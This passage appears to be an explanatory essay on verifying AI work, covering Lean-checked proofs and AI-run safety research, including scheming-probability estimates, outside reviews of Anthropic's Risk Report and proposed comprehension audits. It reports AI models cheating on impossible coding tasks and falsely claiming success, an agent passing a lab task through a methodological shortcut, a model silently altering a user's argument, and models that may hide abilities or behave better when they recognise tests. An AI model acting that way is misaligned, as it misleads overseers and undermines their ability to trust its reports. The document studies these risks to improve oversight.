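On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, notes that none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the sign error. Three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the other manuscripts without code, since one day is far too short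 to read them all.

OpenAI could have waited, since its model had written a Lean proof of every result in an earlier release, which the company described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

Anthropic's result of 2 December concerns invariant subspaces. Turning a flat plane by 90 degrees about a point moves every line through that point. If the coordinates may be complex numbers, however, two lines stay in place. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space has at least one such line, which mathematicians use to break the transformation into simpler pieces.

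A Hilbert space is a space with lengths and angles that can have infinitely many dimensions. It was an open question whether every reasonably well-behaved transformation of such a space must leave some smaller closed part of it in place, apart from the single point at the origin. An internal version of Claude showed that the answer is no by finding a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and Claude also wrote it in Lean.

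The website Go Check Yourself (GCY) then rebuilt the proof from scratch. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three kernels accepted the proof, that it contains no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), and that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. People who could not have found the counterexample themselves can repeat these checks on their own computers.

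The checker thus provides a visible outcome, which the drone pilots had and the reactor official lacks. It also scores the result independently, as often as anyone likes, and persuasion cannot affect the kernel's result. A proof has to cover every case the theorem mentions, whereas the programs that Wen and colleagues' reviewers wrongly accepted had passed a few simple tests and failed on other inputs.

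However, checking a proof can take a lot of computing power. Xena describes looking at Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The 13 million lines of code quickly used up the memory of an ordinary machine, and compiling them took a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Saying what was meant

According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the official Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement but "not whether it is the intended statement", a judgment the kernel leaves to people.

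Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example because it is short. It states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive whole numbers and $n$ is at least 3. Xena gives two lines of Lean that appear to state the theorem but use Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. The Lean version is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, but Lean still accepts it as properly formed.

The author would soon discover this mistake, because a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author remembers to exclude zero but writes "for some $n$" instead of "for every $n$".

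| Formal statement, with $n$ at least 3 | Is it true? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| For all whole numbers including zero, and every $n$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ | No | No proof passes |
| For all positive whole numbers, and some $n$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ | Yes, and easy to prove | A short proof passes |
| For all positive whole numbers, and every $n$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ | Yes, and very hard to prove | Anthropic's 13 million lines pass |

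The middle version takes only a few lines to prove. If $c$ is no larger than the bigger of $a$ and $b$, the left side is always greater. If $c$ is larger than both, $c^n$ grows faster and eventually overtakes the sum. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but someone who checked only that it was accepted might mistake it for a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The invariant subspace problem can be misstated in similar ways. If the formal statement had allowed real spaces with any number of dimensions, the 90-degree rotation of the plane would have been a valid counterexample. If it had allowed Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles, already known counterexamples would have been valid. Go Check Yourself therefore unfolded every definition to confirm that the statement was about Hilbert spaces.

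According to Xena, this kind of reading is usually, but not always, easy for a Lean expert. Lean's main library of checked mathematics lacks many advanced definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 further lines of code. The company Axiom Math recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena has met nobody who claims to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

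Xena argues that the best evidence for those definitions is that the proof succeeded. This is reasonable, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the list wrong and the theorem false, just as allowing zero makes Fermat's Last Theorem false. A successful proof is weaker evidence when a mistake could make the statement easier to prove.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main theorem, so readers still need to read the statement that the code proves. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that Xena counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Someone who took the code as confirmation of the whole paper would be accepting a result that Lean's kernel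 hadn't checked.

### A true theorem with the wrong argument

A valid computer-checked proof also doesn't show that the written proof it was based on is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a written proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The written proof wrongly factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 when $x$ is 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without pointing out the change, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the user's argument was wrong.

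They found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four additional derivatives of one function to control another. The corresponding Lean estimate needs five, so it is weaker. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the Lean proof is complete on its own. But a mathematician who wanted to reuse the paper's sharper estimate would have to check it by other means.

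How much this matters depends on what people want from the proof. If they need only to know whether the theorem is true, the Lean code is enough. If they want to learn the method or build on an intermediate step, they need a written argument they can follow, which the kernel has not checked.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in the 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. A sudoku that takes perhaps an hour to solve can be checked in a minute. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Leike saw the same pattern in sport, consumer products and academic research, where a reviewer needs much less time than the author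 did. If the pattern is general, people can supervise AI systems on work they couldn't do themselves.

John Wentworth replied within days in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. The intuition that checking is easier comes from problems in NP, which are by definition those whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample was that it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints the number 1, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Finding out whether it ever stops would require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

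The autumn results support Leike's position about as well as any evidence could. Mathematicians worked on the invariant subspace problem for decades, and a computer can now routinely check the answer. According to de Moura, con-leche can check all of Lean's main library in about 100 seconds.

Still, mathematics was not always this easy to check. The sign error was not caught before publication, and Scholze was unsure of a proof he had written himself. A Lean proof is easy to check because a person or AI system has already done the extra work of breaking it into steps that a simple program can follow. This supports Wentworth's point that easy checking is a property of particular problems, but it also suggests a way around the counterexample. An overseer seldom has to judge an arbitrary program, and can instead require that each program come with a proof that it stops.

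Such a rule would reject some programs that do stop, because they lack a proof, and in October it would have turned away more than half of OpenAI's manuscripts, most of which may well be right. But the false acceptance rate would be close to zero, however persuasive the rejected work was. That is a much better tradeoff than the official could get by becoming warier and rejecting one reactor in five at random.

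The rule also requires a formal statement of what the overseer wants, and Wentworth's objection still applies to that requirement. Bastounis and colleagues prove that translating ambiguous mathematical text faithfully into formal language is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs stop. Their result covers the worst cases, and an expert can still see at a glance that the misstated version of Fermat's theorem fails to exclude zero. But it shows that the remaining difficulty lies in the translation, which Lean leaves to people.

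### Where a comparable checker exists

Software comes closest to mathematics. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every input. As with Fermat, someone has to decide what "correct" means. A natural requirement is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would meet this requirement, so the specification should also cover size.

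| Work | What a program can check | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the factors of a large number | That they multiply to give the number | Almost nothing |
| Theorem with a formal proof | That the statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the intended statement |
| Program with a formal specification | That every input meets the specification | Whether the specification covers what users need |
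| Program with ordinary tests | The inputs in the tests | All other inputs |
| Reactor design | Calculations within a mathematical model | Whether the model describes the real reactor |
| Advice on a new policy | Very little | Nearly everything |

Most software has to be checked with ordinary tests, because few programs have a complete formal specification. An AI system that can write long proofs makes such specifications more worthwhile, since writing the proofs used to take the most effort. For policy advice, or for research on whether an AI system has safe aims, nobody has yet written a formal statement whose proof would show that the work is correct.

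A computer-checked proof would only partly help the official assess the reactor. Suppose the AI system proves that in its model of the plant, the fuel stays at a safe temperature for a day after any one pump fails. A kernel can confirm the proof, and the official can read the statement and ask what happens if two pumps fail. That is better than a file the official can't assess at all. But engineers who know what to measure must still test whether the equations match how coolant behaves in a real pipe. If the model leaves out corrosion, the kernel will still accept a valid proof, but the proof won't account for corrosion in the real pipes.

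## Safety research carried out by AI agents

Before a company releases a new AI model, somebody has to judge whether it will behave well once people rely on it. AI agents do a growing share of the research behind that judgement. No proof checker can confirm the conclusion, so people have to decide whether to believe it.

### What agents already do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those involving writing the code that serves models to users. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had required at least one human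 intervention. OpenAI stressed at the time that people set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a system.

These figures cover all AI research, not just safety research, and they don't show how well anyone understood the work. A researcher who intervenes may have read the code and found a mistake, or may only have noticed that the run failed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* makes this point and finds the same problem in Anthropic's figures. In August, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, meaning that it did most of the work on those tasks from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can approve a result without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

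### The overall safety assessment

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research done by AI agents could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent tries to deceive them. All four researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps people assess the next. The result is an overall safety assessment, which estimates

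$$P(\text{Agent } N{+}1 \text{ is not scheming} \mid \text{evidence})$$

An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys Agent $N+1$, which then joins the research on Agent $N+2$.

Estimates of the chance that an agent is scheming have to be calibrated as well as low. Among agents that researchers rate as 1 percent likely to be scheming, about one in a hundred should actually be scheming. If researchers estimate 1 percent for each of five generations but the true chance is 10 percent each time, they will think there is a 95 percent chance that none of the agents was scheming, when the real chance is 59 percent.

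Bowkis and colleagues focus on the possibility that the plan fails because the research contains serious mistakes nobody catches, so people deploy the next agent with confidence. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first agent could already be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody could find a way to make the next agent safe, in which case people would at least know that they had failed.

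### Fuzzy tasks

A task is called crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. Others are hard to supervise because people systematically misjudge the answer.

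Researchers who make models more capable can usually measure their progress directly. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Safety researchers can't measure what they care about as directly, because they can't put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about a different and more capable system.

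The reactor official lacks competence that engineers have. When AI agents carry out safety research, even specialists may lack the competence to evaluate it. They could have every log and result and still disagree about what an honesty test measures.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that whole fields have misjudged evidence before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after new experiments and a better theory. Physics recovered because its hypotheses were easy to test and a wrong one did little damage in the meantime. But an overly optimistic safety assessment may lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

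### The right number from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a field study by Passi and Singh (Data & Society, July 2026), shows how such a mistake can get past a careful team. It describes a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents do ordinary scientific work.

In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare their speed when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory averages the speed of each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of tracking data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

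Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. Some programming languages number the first video frame zero and others number it one. An agent that passes data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one frame, and the code will still run and produce a plausible graph. The lead researcher had a quick check for larger errors, but it requires knowing how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one leg's line on the graph should rise as the other's falls.

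Even reading everything an agent did can be impractical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They argue that companies more readily give users pause buttons and approval prompts than ways to know when to use them.

This evidence comes from a handful of tasks in one laboratory, so it shows how these mistakes happen but not how often. The scientists also had advantages that safety researchers often lack: a reference answer, an accepted method to compare the agent's work with, and no deployment waiting on the result.

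### Why agents' mistakes may be harder to find

People make undetected mistakes in safety research too. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss, as happened with the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer looking for faulty statistics could easily overlook the file name.

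Agents produce more research than people do, which leaves people less time to review each piece. Later, agents may invent the measures that other agents try to improve, and a flaw in one measure would then affect every study that uses it. The argument that a very capable system is safe may depend on concepts that people can't follow at all.

The evidence for this is still limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent. Newer models seem to cheat less, and many of these mistakes were easy to catch. The paper doesn't measure how often agents or people make undetected mistakes in safety research, so its comparison of the two is a prediction.

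### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every individual study is sound. Suppose an agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If they all depend on the same theory of why models behave as they do, they are much less reassuring than they seem.

To put numbers on this, suppose scheming is as likely as not at the start, and that each paper's reassuring result is three times as likely if the new agent isn't scheming as if it is. Let $c$ be the chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would produce the same reassuring results as any other. After $n$ papers,

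$$\text{odds of scheming} = \frac{1-c}{3^n} + c$$

| Papers | Chance of scheming if the theory is certain | Chance of scheming if the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 9% |

After the first few papers, more of the same kind add almost nothing. A fast team of agents could write a hundred, and the chance would still be about one in eleven. If one of those papers instead tested the theory the others share, it would add more than the other ninety-nine combined.

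Connections between studies can be hard to see. Agents share training data and methods, and their human reviewers share biases. The connections can also change. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every study based on the assumption that it couldn't will fail at the same time. Selecting a few key papers makes the arithmetic easier, but the result then depends on who selects them.

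Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines several kinds of evidence to support one of its main claims, that severe, pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Four narrower claims support this, based on earlier models, on experiments with training designed to cause trouble, on how the company trained these particular models, and on direct tests of their behaviour. Each narrower claim rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The combined claim can reasonably be stronger, but only to the extent that the four could fail independently. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they behave better when they recognise a test, the evidence from earlier models and from the latest tests could be wrong in the same direction.

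The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. The review may well catch mistakes, but it is a less independent check than an outside review because Claude shares much of its training with the models being assessed.

### An outside review

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

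Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. Some examples omitted from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers therefore lacked relevant information, in addition to any competence they lacked.

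Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe, and it is easier to test than a model's aims. If a model repeatedly fails at the steps a catastrophe would require, people don't need to know its aims. The test can still mislead if a model hides its abilities, a possibility Anthropic lists among its report's limitations. More importantly, this reason weakens as models become more capable, so the case for safety has to depend more on their aims.

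That may happen soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal information. It agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Replies and remedies

A company that refused to use agents would still have to judge its next model from indirect tests, with less help to run them. Its assessment would be flawed with or without agents, but using them could improve it if they found more mistakes than they introduced. This is a strong argument against keeping agents out of safety research, though it is less useful for deciding whether a particular assessment is good enough to act on.

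A second reply is that each generation may differ only a little from the last, so mistakes show up while they are still small. Bowkis and colleagues concede that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. Gradual deployment should reveal faults that appear in everyday use, but months of good behaviour would be weak evidence against scheming, because an agent with a hidden objective has a reason to behave well until it can succeed. Google's accident also showed that training can remove warning signs from a model's reasoning while the behaviour continues.

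Researchers can create cases with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents research questions that people answered after the agents' training data ended. Both methods would be a considerable advance because they would give a false acceptance rate for real research, though that rate might not apply to mistakes that nobody knows how to plant.

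One of two main approaches proposed for training agents to do the hard tasks well is to train them on related tasks that are easier to score and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a better one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. Nobody can check how well the skill carried over without being able to judge the harder task.

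The other approach is scalable oversight, which here usually means splitting a judgement into smaller ones. Some of the smaller questions would still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine answers that depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose that an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its success would measure how much the condensed version had kept. People could read a few studies properly, although a mistake shared by all the originals would probably remain in the condensed version.

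### The five conditions

People want an agent that isn't scheming, which is a fairly clear goal, though they still have to decide how small a risk is acceptable, and researchers define scheming in somewhat different ways. The goal is only slightly less clear than it was for the drone pilots.

People cannot see the outcome when they make the decision. They may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after deployment, when the failure is harmful and perhaps irreversible, and they may never discover that an assessment was too pessimistic.

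People do have information about how much risk the public will accept, but the AI agent has the private information that matters most. In shared control, the robot arm has to infer its user's hidden goal from how the user steers, whereas in a safety assessment people have to infer from the agent's behaviour whether it has a hidden goal. Bayes' rule works the same way in both cases, but the user steers to help the robot infer the goal correctly, while a scheming agent would choose its behaviour to mislead the people assessing it.

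Some parts of the research can be scored independently. A program can check whether code runs, and researchers know what they trained into a deliberately misbehaving model. But nobody has a known correct answer for whether a new and more capable agent is scheming, so researchers can't measure how well calibrated the final estimate is, even though calibration is its most important property.

Agents can run thousands of tests in the laboratory. But the conclusive test of oversight is to deploy an agent where it could do serious harm, which a company can't easily repeat and might not be able to repeat at all.

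### Understanding instead of an outcome

If people can't tell whether an assessment was right, they could at least insist on understanding how it was made. *Comprehension Audits*, published in October 2026, proposes a way to enforce this. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and prepare questions without telling the team. They then call the people responsible, at short notice, to a meeting that resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. The team can use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce answers.

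At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the work. If nobody can, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team understands it. Repeated failures would bring stricter limits. If a share $p$ of the work would fail, $n$ random audits find at least one failure with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. A 99 percent chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if one piece in twenty would.

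The proposal is a response to signs that people are reading less of what they approve. In open-source AI projects, the typical regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code in spring 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, even on code with no detectable sign of AI use. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understood less, and the leading companies' private projects may differ.

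A fictional example in the paper shows what an audit could catch. A team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. When asked what happens if a test stops early, the team leader says the system excludes that version. The code actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished version could win. The team fails the audit, even though its work showed all the usual signs of good engineering. An audit could catch the fruit-fly shortcut in the same way, by asking how the agent averaged the flies.

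In a second fictional example, a test gives an odd result, so an engineer runs it again, gets a normal result and reports that one, but can't justify ignoring the first. The team passes because the engineer understands what happened and the auditors treat the flawed analysis as an error of scientific judgement. They would recommend more rigour, but they don't count such errors as failures. The audits also don't require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can yet do so reliably.

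Both exclusions are sensible for a test of whether staff still follow their own work, but they also mean that a safety assessment could pass the test and still be wrong about whether the model is safe. *Comprehension Audits* describes its proposal as an early warning and a safety brake, and doesn't claim it would make automated research safe. No company has tried it yet. The paper estimates that a pilot of at least 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. If the pilot found no gaps, that could mean staff understood their work well or the audits were poor at finding gaps.

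In some fields, evaluators can test understanding instead of waiting for an outcome. Regulators, for example, license nuclear operators partly by examining what they know. This works because decades of experiments and reactor operation have tested the underlying theory, so an operator who understands it can predict what a reactor will do. AI researchers have no comparable theory of why a model behaves as it does. They are closer to the physicists who believed in the aether, many of whom understood the theory well even though it was wrong.
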